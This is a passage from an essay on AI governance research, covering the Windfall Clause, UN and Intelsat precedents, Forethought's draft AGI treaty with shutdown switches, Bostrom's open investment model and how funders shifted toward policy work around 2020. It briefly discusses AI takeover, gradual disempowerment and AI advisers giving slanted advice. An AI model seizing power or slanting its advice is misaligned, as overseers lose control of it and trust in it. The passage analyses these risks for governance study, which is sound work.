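The company owes just under 10% of its profits. The low 1% band exists partly to show that signatories mean to keep the promise and to test the arrangement before the sums become very large.

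O'Keefe and colleagues estimated what this promise would cost a company in 2019. They assumed that the company had a 1% chance of earning such profits and that, if it did, it would owe the same sum every year forever. They discounted future payments at 10% a year, because a company gives less weight to later payments, and put the expected cost at about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor had given in cash in 2015.

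The published figure looks too low. At a 10% discount rate, payments of $488.12 billion a year forever are worth about $4.9 trillion in 2060. Discounting that over 41 years gives about $98 billion, so a 1% chance of owing those payments should cost about $1 billion. The correction doesn't change the conclusion, since a large technology company could afford either sum.

The legal argument depends on this low cost. Directors of American companies must act in the company's interests, but courts give them a lot of freedom to judge what those interests are, and have allowed charitable gifts whose benefits to the company are intangible. Courts also judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the Clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that later earned him over $5.3 billion before tax. Investors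 had valued the whole company at $100 million earlier in 2005. The options were reasonable pay at the time because nobody knew they would be worth so much.

The same reasoning implies that the opportunity to sign won't last. If a company in 2026 saw a 20% chance of reaching windfall profits in 2030 and owing the same annual sum from then on, the expected cost would be about $670 billion, roughly a thousand times the published figure. Directors would find that much harder to defend as ordinary philanthropy. A company's lawyers can therefore approve the promise most easily when a windfall seems least likely, which is also when the promise matters least to the people making it.

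Many people would rather tax such profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxation might be better overall, but argued that the Clause needs only the consent of individual companies and can send money across borders. *Democratising AI* (2023) similarly presents the Clause as a middle way, given doubts that taxes could capture a monopolist's profits. O'Keefe and colleagues also worried that companies would evade the promise through accounting tricks or break it outright. They thought that careful drafting would help with the tricks, but that the Clause alone probably couldn't stop a company determined to break its promise.

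The Clause does not address power. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted whoever decides how to spend the money to be effective, accountable and legitimate, but they did not describe an institution that would ensure this. Under the Clause, the company's owners also keep all their votes. Even a company whose profits equalled gross world product would keep about 53% of them under these rates.

### What states have accepted before

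Researchers can consult the historical record on agreements between states. Researchers at Forethought replaced the question of what an international AGI body should look like with questions about how earlier bodies were created and what terms powerful countries accepted.

The first case is the United Nations. In *Research note on the UN Charter*, van der Merwe and Hadshar tried to separate what was bound to happen from what could easily have gone differently. They spent only 20 hours on it, and no specialist reviewed it. They judged the great powers' veto close to inevitable, because the US Congress insisted on having one and the Soviet Union would then need one too. France's permanent seat on the Security Council was far less certain. Britain wanted another European power there to balance American influence, and the French themselves needed persuading.

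This history also bears on Dafoe's prediction that an early blueprint for AI would almost certainly fail. Leo Pasvolsky, an official at the US State Department, began planning a new international organisation in 1939. In the early 1940s a State Department subcommittee met 45 times in nine months, and by the end of 1943 the American draft had a small executive council with a great-power veto, an assembly of all nations, a secretariat and a court. The Charter that 50 countries signed in June 1945 has all of these. The first atomic bomb was tested three weeks later, so the basic design also survived the arrival of a weapon that few of the negotiators knew about.

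That is a counterexample, though a limited one. Pasvolsky worked for the most powerful government in the negotiations, could revise his draft as the war went on, and had the League of Nations as a recent example of what to avoid. Campaign groups at the final conference had much less influence. They got human rights and education into the text, but the delegates ignored them on the veto and on security. The veto that made the Charter acceptable to the great powers also left the organisation largely ineffective during the Cold War.

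The second case gives a designer more to copy. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the money and technology to build the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations. In 1964, two years after Congress passed the founding law, the United States signed an agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

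Voting shares were based on the use of international telephone lines, which gave the United States 60.1% at first and never less than 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from other members holding at least 12.5% of the vote. Since those members initially held 39.9%, they could block a decision only if countries with more than 27.4%, over two-thirds of the non-American votes, withheld support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so if they sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not prevent it.

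Forethought concluded that a leading country can keep primary control of a project while giving its allies meaningful influence. The voting rules suggest that the influence was modest. Members made most decisions unanimously, which could mean that the United States adjusted its proposals to win support or that the others saw no point in resisting. Minutes of the meetings might show which, so historians could test the claim.

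Intelsat shows that countries can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value. It is much less clear whether they could do the same with AGI. Armed forces ran separate satellites for their secret communications, but an AGI project could not easily keep military uses apart from civilian ones. Also, no member could have used Intelsat's satellites to disarm the others. On the other hand, the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands make chips and chip-making machines that nobody can currently replace. Those allies could therefore ask for better terms than Europe got in 1964.

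Forethought did not try to settle whether an international AGI project would be desirable. It also deferred most of what a constitution has to settle: membership, voting shares, the division of benefits and enforcement.

### An arrangement with an expiry date

Intelsat's members reached agreement quickly partly because they postponed the permanent terms. The 1964 agreement was temporary and required the United States to convene negotiations for a permanent one. Those talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of votes at 40% and eventually took management of the system away from the American company that had run it.

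Forethought recommended the same approach for an AGI project that might become a world government. It argued that people would design the permanent government much better after more thought and with AGI's help. This is an example of deferral, or leaving a question to later decision-makers who should know more. The question becomes which terms a few countries could tolerate for several years, rather than which constitution would be best for a world with AGI.

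A draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets a specific deadline for the permanent arrangements, which would have to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to making computer chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

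The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the project's rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Countries would vote in proportion to their ownership, and companies would have no votes. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, including amendments to the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes.

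These numbers are specific enough to reveal a flaw. At the beginning nobody has bought the last 23%, so if unsold shares don't count, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, slightly more than two-thirds. The same is true if companies buy the whole 23%, assuming their missing votes are left out of the total. In either case the United States could pass any major decision alone, including an amendment that cancels the deadline.

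Forethought's summary of the plan contains a second rule that would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six out of nine, to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty omits that rule. The omission is easy to fix, and readers can find it only because the draft gives specific numbers. Forethought published the details so that readers could find such problems, and warned that many of the details were surely wrong.

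A harder problem is whether the strongest member would respect the deadline. The UN Charter also provided for a later conference to review it, but van der Merwe and Hadshar note that the conference, due in 1955, never took place. Intelsat's members did renegotiate, but in circumstances that might not recur. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so it made sense for the United States to take favourable terms early and accept weaker ones later. With AGI, the leading country's advantage could grow during those five years, and Forethought acknowledged that the United States might then be less willing to make such a trade.

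The plan has physical safeguards against this. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut down the data centres, and, if the technology allowed it, no one could run the AI models unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would give the smaller founders something to bargain with at the deadline, as long as the switches still worked and the United States had not secretly built a second system. The draft has no rule for what happens if the negotiators fail to agree.

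Another proposal, in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), would leave even more until later. The United States would pause frontier AI development for one month once AI crossed agreed thresholds, and other countries would join it to draft treaties. A month is very little time for this work. In 1944 the great powers spent nearly seven weeks at Dumbarton Oaks agreeing on an outline of the United Nations, with years of American drafts to start from.

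### Adapting the public company

Bostrom suggested in 2025 that AGI might arrive too soon for a new treaty, and he proposed using an existing legal form instead. Under his model, which he called open global investment, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. Each company's home government would regulate it for safety and promise not to seize it. Bostrom replaced the question of who ought to govern AGI with a comparison between this model and realistic alternatives, such as a national project run like the Manhattan Project.

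His case for its fairness includes a calculation with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient for the world's wealth is about 0.89, and Bostrom estimated 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of shares. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned a national project in exactly equal parts and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be

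1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

By this measure, even the very unequal stock market spreads ownership more widely than a perfectly equal American project would.

The calculation is a poor guide to control, because shares need not carry equal votes. As an illustration, Bostrom suggested three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 90% of a company's shares were in the first class, 9% in the second and 1% in the third, the owners of that last 1% would have about 85% of the votes. Bostrom wanted both profits and votes to be widely spread, but founders may prefer to keep control. Anthropic's founders would keep it under the company's proposed share structure.

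Some critics doubted that governments would keep the promise not to seize a company. China's government exerts a lot of control over Chinese firms, and even the American government might not be able to bind itself. Bostrom replied that this affects how likely the model is to come about, not how desirable it would be. That is a weak reply, since he recommended the model largely because it was realistic. The model itself gave him a better argument, that politicians and wealthy people who own shares have a personal reason to protect the company's property rights. That might protect an ordinary company, but a government would have a much stronger motive to seize one whose product could overpower the state.

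Others complained that the model does nothing about dangerous AI systems and doesn't lead toward a pause in development. Bostrom answered that governments could add safety rules and international agreements, but agreed that people who want to stop AGI altogether need a different proposal.

One critic had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he didn't want to add to the risk of a catastrophe. He objected that the model would let founders and early investors make enormous fortunes from work that had endangered everyone. Bostrom thought that society should generally not confiscate what people had earned under the existing rules, though he was open to higher taxes on the largest gains. They disagree about what people deserve, so comparing Gini coefficients can't resolve the dispute.

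Bostrom intended the model only for the period before full superintelligence. He found it very hard to imagine good government after that point, and hoped that later leaders would see more clearly and have superintelligent advisers. The model therefore has no deadline for moving to something better, which would require the shareholders and the host government to give up power.

### Whether competition would let states protect their citizens

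Forethought's plan and Bostrom's both rely on governments continuing to look after their own people. In July 2025, two speakers at a workshop in Canada's AI research community disagreed about whether competing states could keep doing so. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* briefly summarizes both talks. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented joint work with Dafoe. Citing historical parallels, he argued that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their citizens.

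Liam Patell, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, replied using evolutionary game theory, which studies how more successful strategies displace less successful ones. He argued that competing states can settle into a stable pattern that preserves their citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when there are only two of them.

A simpler textbook game, which is not Patell's model, shows why the number of rivals might matter. Suppose that two states each choose every year between protecting their citizens and squeezing them to free up resources for the rivalry. If both protect, each government scores 3. If both squeeze, each scores 1. If only one squeezes, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each government protects its citizens until the other stops, and then squeezes from that point on. If d is the chance that the rivalry continues for another year, protecting is worth 3 ÷ (1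 − d) in total, and squeezing first is worth 5 + d ÷ (1 − d). Protecting pays at least as well when

3 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 5 + d ÷ (1 − d), or d ≥ 0.5

With a 90% chance of another year, protecting is worth 30 and squeezing 14. With a 20% chance, squeezing wins by 5.25 to 3.75.

In this game, citizens are safe only while both governments expect the rivalry to continue. If a year's lead in AI could settle it permanently, each government would have a reason to squeeze its own citizens before the other did. More rivals would cause a different problem: if one of ten governments retaliates against an offender by squeezing its own citizens, it also alarms the eight that had kept protecting theirs, and they may respond in the same way.

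Exchanges like this one are rare in work on ideal governance. MacInnes made a general claim, Patell named a condition under which it might fail, and others can now ask whether the condition holds. Several countries and companies are developing advanced AI, so a result that needed exactly two competitors would offer limited reassurance. Both talks were short, though, and Duvenaud, who organised the workshop, later wished he had pushed the speakers for more precise hypotheses.

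The formal approach also leaves out a large part of the original question. A model that treats each state as a single player may show whether states can protect their citizens without putting themselves at too great a disadvantage, but it can't show which courts or voting rules would make a government want to protect them.

### When an error would come to light

All of these approaches led to claims that evidence could count against, but in some cases the evidence would arrive too late to be useful.

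| Claim | What would count against it | When people could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Most political views support a guaranteed minimum once the world is rich enough | A common view for which the argument fails | Now |
| Directors may lawfully promise to share a windfall | A court ruling against a company that signed | Soon after a company signs |
| A dominant country will accept real limits on its votes | Records showing that Intelsat's limits never changed a decision | Now, but only for satellites |
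| A temporary AGI project will give way to a better arrangement | A missed or cancelled deadline | Up to five years after AGI |
| Open investment spreads control more widely than a national project | Founders or one government holding most of the votes | When companies sell their shares |
| Two rival states can go on protecting their citizens | A mistake in the proof, or a third rival | Now |

The historical and formal work did best by this standard, because other researchers can check it today. They can also criticise the vector field approach now, but it leaves the hardest choices to whoever has to weigh the desiderata against each other. The temporary project and open global investment mostly leave those choices to later leaders. That may be sensible if power is still divided when those leaders take over, but otherwise waiting will have settled the question in favour of whoever is strongest.

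The Windfall Clause, the expiry date and the pledge not to seize a company also share a weakness. Each is a promise that requires little sacrifice when it is made and an enormous one when it falls due. Researchers could study that problem without knowing anything about AGI. They could collect interim treaties and temporary constitutions, count how often the strongest party gave up power on time, and check whether its advantage was growing or shrinking when it did. The collection would include Intelsat and the UN review conference that was never held. Forethought is unlikely to build it, because most of its series comes from a line of research it does not currently plan to continue.

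## How funders and institutes moved toward policy-relevant work around 2020

Anyone who wanted to collect interim treaties and temporary constitutions would need a funder. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that Open Philanthropy began supporting work on AI risk in 2015, when few other philanthropists were involved. Its early grants are therefore a fairly good guide to which questions people could get paid to study.

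### Open Philanthropy's grants from 2015 to 2020

In 2020 Open Philanthropy published a list of the 37 grants it had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Muehlhauser guessed how much of each grant had supported governance work. He put the share at over 90% for 22 grants, under 35% for 11, and somewhere in between for the other four. Most of the 11 went to organisations with several aims, such as the Future of Humanity Institute and the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

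Fourteen of the 22 grants that were almost entirely for governance date from 2020. The table sorts all 22 by recipient and adds up the amounts. "At least" marks a total that leaves out one or two grants.

| Recipient | 2016–2018 | 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 4 grants, $2.5 million | 3 grants, at least $0.5 million |
| Think tanks, policy forums and consultancies | 3 grants, at least $0.4 million | 10 grants, $56.8 million |
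| Individuals | None | 2 grants, at least $15,000 |

One $55 million grant accounts for nearly all the money in the second column. The table gives amounts for 12 of the other 14 later grants, which total a little over $2.3 million. Five of the seven earlier grants total about $2.9 million. The recipients changed more clearly, with think tanks, forums and consultancies receiving three of the seven early grants and nine of the 14 later ones.

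The earliest of the 22 grants came closest to studying a world with AGI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy awarded the economist Robin Hanson a grant that eventually totalled $277,435 over three years. Hanson planned to assume that human-level AI would come from the steady accumulation of ordinary software tools, with no single group in control, and to work out the social consequences during and after the change. He already had an outline, and Open Philanthropy was fairly confident that nobody else would pay for the project. It also hoped that others would analyse different scenarios in the same way.

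Its main worry was that the scenario might prove unlikely in ways that could have been foreseen. That was reasonable, since companies built today's leading systems by training large models rather than by accumulating software tools. Several companies do compete to build them, however, as Hanson assumed. In any case, Hanson proposed a "mostly positive analysis", which in economics means describing what would happen without judging it, and did not propose to work out which institutions people in that world should choose.

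Open Philanthropy also supported Dafoe early, with two gifts to Yale University totalling $299,320 for his research on the global politics of advanced AI. After he moved to Oxford, it gave about $430,000 more for the same subject in 2018, the year he published his agenda. These gifts are probably the closest it came to funding ideal governance, but their stated purpose matches the AI politics cluster of his agenda.

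The largest early grant was $1,536,222 in 2017 for a fellowship, research and meetings on governance and policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*. Open Philanthropy was also already funding work in Washington. Its *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* records $400,352 in 2018 for outreach led by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy.

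### The grants to Washington

The $55 million went to Georgetown University in 2019 to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises the US government on AI and national security. That was nearly 200 times the size of Hanson's grant. The centre's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency and sat on a commission on AI that Congress created in 2018.

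Open Philanthropy expected governments to face more frequent demands to act on AI if the technology kept improving quickly. The effects of government action would depend on details that were hard to foresee in 2019, so Open Philanthropy wanted policymakers to have good advisers when those details became clear. It also worried that national security officials were too focused on keeping a technological lead and paid too little attention to accidents and arms races.

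The funder had reservations about the CSET grant, similar to those a sceptic might have about ideal governance. The benefits and risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood, so the grant might be premature. By drawing attention to AI and security, CSET might also prompt premature and harmful regulation. Uncertainty about whether a goal would do good or harm counted against many possible grants, but the funder still made this one, the largest on the list. It trusted Matheny's team to be careful, and a think tank can change its advice as it learns more, whereas a published constitution stays the same until someone revises it.

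By purpose, the 15 grants from 2019 and 2020 divide roughly as follows:

- Five concerned security and competition between countries.
- Four supported advice to policymakers or discussion with them.
- Three concerned assurance, meaning ways to gain justified confidence that an AI system will work safely.
- Two supported researchers and students.
- One supported research on how AI might develop.

None was for designing long-run institutions.

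The discussions mostly took place at the Wilson Center, a policy forum that ran AI seminars for congressional staff, executive branch officials and some members of Congress. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave it $368,440 over two years, partly to help "identify and empower influential experts" in Washington. Four months later Open Philanthropy added $496,540 for more seminars.

Many of the other grants were small and meant to test whether a larger project made sense. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) $118,307 to explore projects on AI accidents when countries are competing over technology, and gave Stanford's security centre $67,000 for the same subject. It also gave the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) $24,350 to look into possible governance projects. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*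 records another $116,744 in October 2020 for work by Paul Scharre.

Funding also went to assurance work. Andrew Lohn of RAND used $30,751 from Open Philanthropy to study the state of assurance methods, and received another $15,000 from it for a paper on AI systems whose failure could endanger people. The consultancy WestExec had a $540,000 contract for a report about the Department of Defense, according to Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems*.

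Some of these funding relationships grew. In July 2022 CNAS received $5,149,398 over three years, about 36 times its two 2020 grants combined, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. A later grant of $42 million brought CSET's total funding to more than $100 million, according to CSET. When Matheny became president of RAND, he received another $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, some of it on training people in technology policy, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. The funder was backing specific people as much as specific questions, which is close to what Dafoe's field-building model recommends.

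### What the funder was looking for

In 2020 Open Philanthropy said its priorities were research into how AI might develop and which goals would help, work toward goals it already favoured, field-building, and training or advice for governments and companies. It did not require grantees to care about transformative AI. It expected to fund some explicit analysis of the very long run, but said much of its money would go to "more immediate, tractable issues" with a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome.

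Institutional design could qualify under the first of these priorities, because it bears on which nearer goals are worth pursuing. Muehlhauser, who made most of the grants, also included one example of it, O'Keefe and colleagues' Windfall Clause, among the work he thought had probably helped, if only slightly. But someone proposing to compare constitutions for a world with AGI would have had to persuade him that the results would matter, which CSIS did not have to do when it proposed to study accidents.

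The list also omits some long-run work. Grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, which employed Bostrom and housed Dafoe's group, went toward many subjects, and usually nobody knew how much had supported governance. A list of grants also excludes the time of Open Philanthropy's own staff, such as the hours Karnofsky later spent on his post about ideal governance.

### What GovAI published

Dafoe's group at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), would have been the most natural place for research on ideal governance. GovAI listed one major report, nine academic publications, one doctoral thesis and two technical reports for 2019, and two major reports and 15 academic publications for 2020. Five papers appear in both lists because a conference accepted them in 2019 and published them in 2020.

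| Main subject | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| International politics and state power | 3 | 5 |
| Conduct of AI companies and researchers | 2 | 4 |
| Technical advances and tools | 1 | 4 |
| Public opinion | 2 | 1 |
| Global governance in general | 2 | 0 |
| The field's own priorities | 1 | 1 |
| Long-run institutional design | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 17 |

Over 2019 and 2020, three separate works out of 25 dealt with long-run design. The Windfall Clause counts in both years. The other two were O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019), which proposed legal tools for agreements that have to survive the arrival of transformative AI, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's vector field chapter (2020).

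Some of the sorting is debatable. A generous reader could count both of the 2019 papers on global governance. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is about technologies that would devastate civilisation unless the world changed how it is governed, and the other paper is about whether international AI governance should have a central body. The same reader might add a 2020 paper on "structured transparency", which means arranging who can learn what from sensitive data, because Dafoe's agenda included the question of what information must pass to whom. The count would then be four of 13 in 2019 and three of 17 in 2020.

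On the table's count, the share fell only from 15% to 12%, and one more long-run paper in 2020 would have reversed the fall. On the generous count, it fell from 31% to 18%, partly because GovAI published more on other subjects. Work on the two long-run papers published in 2020 began before that year. Bostrom and his co-authors had a version of their chapter by 2018, and the Windfall Clause dates from 2019. The two papers are therefore not evidence that anyone at GovAI began a new project of this kind in 2020.

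The group's other activities show its shift toward current policy more clearly. In 2019 two people associated with GovAI, Jeffrey Ding and Helen Toner, testified to the US Congress about AI in China, and the group helped answer a US government request for comments on AI standards. In 2020 it responded to the European Commission's plans for AI. It also held a webinar on institutional design that year, but the subject was Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post.

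Funding and staffing moved in a similar direction. In 2020 GovAI received $450,000 from Open Philanthropy for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)*. That year's two senior visitors, Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager, specialized in international relations. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on both the vector field chapter and the Windfall Clause, was by then at CSET. GovAI's core team grew from seven researchers to nine without adding much work on ideal governance.

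### Dafoe's case for a broad portfolio

Dafoe explained the reasoning for this breadth in his September 2020 essay. He wanted the field to prepare for all three futures he pictured for AI: superintelligence, an ecology of systems, and a general-purpose technology.

Dafoe saw three main problems in the superintelligence picture. Developers have to make the system safe, rivals have to avoid racing each other, and whoever builds the system has to decide how to control it and share the gains. He called the last problem "constitution design", and it is the closest thing in the essay to ideal governance.

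The change in framing gave ideal governance a smaller place even before anyone considered whether it was tractable. If a hypothetical field of 36 researchers were divided equally among the three branches of the 2018 agenda, 12 would work on ideal governance. If it were instead divided equally among the three pictures, and the superintelligence group were then divided equally among its three problems, only four would work on constitution design. Dafoe proposed no such numbers, and ideal governance never had a third of the field.

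The other two pictures draw attention to what Dafoe called structural risks, where harm comes from how a technology changes society rather than from one person's malice or carelessness. The combustion engine brought suburban sprawl, tank warfare and climate change, and no single inventor or driver could have prevented them. Similarly, better sensors might help one country find another's nuclear submarines, making a first strike more tempting. Competition might also erode anything people value that gets in the way of winning, such as privacy or equality. Dafoe compared work on these background causes to preventing cancer by reducing smoking, which can save more lives than better chemotherapy.

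Where a funder should put its money depends on how it expects AI to develop. If superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and suddenly, the funder should concentrate on the few groups that might build it. If AI is more like electricity, it could cause harm in many ways and existing governments will strongly influence the outcome, so the field needs experts on nuclear weapons, competition law, trade and much else. Dafoe wanted the field to become a "Metropolis" with close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an "Island".

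This is a good argument for hiring widely, but it doesn't justify neglecting institutional design. If existing institutions will shape the outcome, how people might redesign them matters a great deal. A diverse portfolio should also fund some work on a subject that hardly anyone studies. Dafoe acknowledged that giving some weight to nearly everything makes it harder to set priorities, and he did not rank the options.

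The essay also came too late to have caused most of the change. CSET opened in 2019, and Open Philanthropy made its large grants to WestExec and the Wilson Center in the first half of 2020. GovAI and Open Philanthropy did not reach their views independently. Open Philanthropy paid for much of GovAI's work, and Dafoe thanked Muehlhauser for comments on the essay. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if two unconnected groups had reached the same conclusion.

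### Whether interest in the question declined

The field did little work on ideal governance even before 2020. The subject was already the smallest part of Dafoe's agenda, and none of the seven governance grants from 2016 to 2018 was specifically for it. The amount of other work in the field changed around 2020, but GovAI produced two works a year on ideal governance both before and after.

Demand from governments explains much of that growth. Congress had created a commission on AI, American officials were asking for comments on standards, and the European Commission was consulting on rules. A researcher could answer these requests and still think the long-run question was more important. But an institute with nine researchers couldn't respond to every consultation without giving up other work.

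Demand only partly explains this shift, however. Open Philanthropy made the CSET grant because it expected demand to grow, and by paying for the seminars and reports itself, it helped create the market for policy advice. Muehlhauser also suggested why few people shared the funder's focus on transformative AI: the issues were speculative, lay beyond most people's planning horizon, and might be "intractable until a later time". He considered these reasons understandable, and they concern when such questions can be answered rather than whether they matter.

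The published grants don't show whether Open Philanthropy rejected proposals on institutional design or never received any. Its enthusiasm for Hanson's ready-made outline suggests that a well-prepared applicant might have had a chance, at least in 2016. If few people applied, the shortage may have begun with researchers rather than funders, although researchers also tend to propose what they think funders want.

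### Funding for long-run questions by 2026

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 because it was working with more donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It also has a team that plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years.

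Most of its published priorities concern the systems that companies are building now. Berger and Oehlsen group its work under visibility into what AI can do, safeguards against the worst outcomes, and the capacity to respond. The safeguards they consider valuable include research into possible international institutions, safety standards, and rules for large developers.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, listed six eligible subjects: technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law and strategic analysis. A study of how to govern an international AGI project could have qualified under several. Applicants had to explain how their work would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and the funder preferred a clear scope, a specific audience and an established institution. These criteria are sensible,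 but they favour subjects that already have institutions and an audience.

Coefficient Giving now supports the creation of new institutions. In *About Project Tailwind*, it invites people to found ambitious AI safety organisations and says that AI lacks equivalents of aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors. Such bodies would help check powerful companies, but deciding who should control those companies is a separate task.

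Another programme comes closer to planning for a transformed world. In June 2026, Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10–30 million on research into how transformative AI would affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The money is for studying consequences such as lost jobs, not for building AI tools. This suggests that a large funder will fund research on a post-AGI world when the question concerns a field it already knows, such as global health. Other funders have moved into related questions. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that the philanthropic adviser Longview runs a Digital Minds Fund, whose subject bears on who should count as a member of a future political community.

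GovAI has also grown. In February 2025 it received two general-support grants totalling $2,995,207 for AI governance research and for building up the research community, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*. Because the grants were for general support, GovAI could choose its own subjects. Some long-run theory continued there, including Patell's work that year on whether competing states can keep protecting their citizens.

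The most direct work on long-run institutions came from Forethought, a small research group that started in mid-2024. When it launched publicly, it had two wealthy private donors, whose money would fund the group at its original size until about March 2026, and it was seeking another $1–2 million. Its founders wanted to study the most important questions they could find, including ones that sounded too strange for ordinary policy debate. Two donors who shared that aim were enough to start the work, whereas a larger funder might have asked for a more specific audience or a clearer path to impact.

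Larger funders have since helped. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reports that Longview and Coefficient Giving evaluated the group and recommended it to other donors. Forethought raised $5.2 million over twelve months from private donors and institutions, according to its *Research on how to navigate the transition*. That is a lot for a subject that had almost no dedicated money in 2020, but Coefficient Giving recently approved about thirty times as much, $160 million, for a single new organisation working on technical alignment.

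Forethought has done the most recent work on governing an AGI project, but only part of its money supports institutional design. Its small staff also spend time on how AI might help someone seize power, what rights digital beings should have and how countries might divide resources in space. Its research plans for 2026 include how to improve the character of AI systems.

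## Good research taste or a blind spot

Forethought's donors may be right to fund research on ideal governance in 2026 even if the field was right to neglect it in 2020. Research taste is skill at choosing questions that are important and answerable. If the field had good taste, researchers left the topic alone because early work would have achieved little. If it had a blind spot, they missed useful work they could have done. Researchers may also have simply followed the available jobs and journals, with hardly anyone considering whether the topic was worth studying.

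### Leaving the question to later designers

The main defence of the neglect is that the question can wait. Forethought and Bostrom both relied on this when they put off the question of how a world with AGI should be permanently governed. People who write a constitution after AGI arrives will know how many projects exist and who controls the armies. They may also have AI systems that can compare every relevant precedent and search a draft for loopholes in an afternoon. A year's work by a researcher in 2020 might add less than a day's work by people with such systems. Someone can accept this argument and still think the question is one of the most important.

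AGI may also make new kinds of institution possible, so a design from 2020 could be obsolete even if its author made no mistakes. A law also needs more certainty than a private bet, because it binds millions of people who never agreed to the speculation. Research doesn't bind anyone, so this is a good reason not to legislate early, but not a reason to avoid research.

Deferral works only if the world has a safe interim arrangement, nobody locks in a bad outcome early, the AI advice is trustworthy, and people have time to use it.

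Somebody has to run an AGI project while everyone else deliberates, so a temporary constitution has to work from the first day even if the permanent one is postponed. If nobody has designed a temporary one, the project's owners or its host government will rule by default. Hardly anyone was working on interim arrangements in 2020 either, and the case for deferring the permanent constitution doesn't justify that neglect.

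Lock-in means that an arrangement or a set of values becomes very hard to change. It can happen suddenly, if one faction takes control of an automated army, or through a series of ordinary decisions. For example, a court might rule that an AI system can own a company, as a sensible way to settle a contract dispute. Ten years later, AI systems might own half the economy and be able to defeat any attempt to reverse the ruling.

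Trustworthy advice is harder to get than capable advice. A company could ask its own AI system how to limit the company's power, but outsiders would have little reason to believe the answer. Even a system that beats experts on every test might give slanted advice on a question with no known correct answer, such as how to govern the world. Someone also has to accept the advice, and a government may replace even an excellent adviser who tells it to give up half its powers.

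Even perfect advice takes time to act on. AI can draft a treaty in seconds, but a rival government still needs time to trust the inspectors, and voters need time to read what they are approving. AI negotiators might speed this up if both sides trusted them.

Early work becomes valuable if any one of these conditions fails. Suppose it is worth nothing if all four hold, and someone is 80% sure they will. Its expected value is then a fifth of what it would be if deferral were impossible. That could justify a few researchers, though probably not a third of the field.

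### Which problems can wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published alongside Forethought's launch post, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered what would follow if AI produced a century of technological progress in a few years. They described "grand challenges", including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorship, a race for resources in space and the treatment of digital beings. They argued that people can't always leave these to future AI systems.

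Their colleague Tom Davidson suggested a way to tell which problems can wait. He was discussing a danger described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). As AI replaces human labour and thinking, people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever seizes power. They would still vote and choose what to buy, but those choices would have less and less effect.

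Davidson's rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), compared a gradual loss of human influence with an AI takeover or a coup by people using AI. By the time anyone notices a coup, it may be too late to respond, and the plotters will fight back. People could study a gradual loss of influence as it happened and use powerful AI to respond. Davidson thought this "suggests punting work on this", or leaving it until later.

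The same test, applied to other problems, splits most of them in two.

| Problem | Likely warning | Needed early | Can probably wait |
|---|---|---|---|
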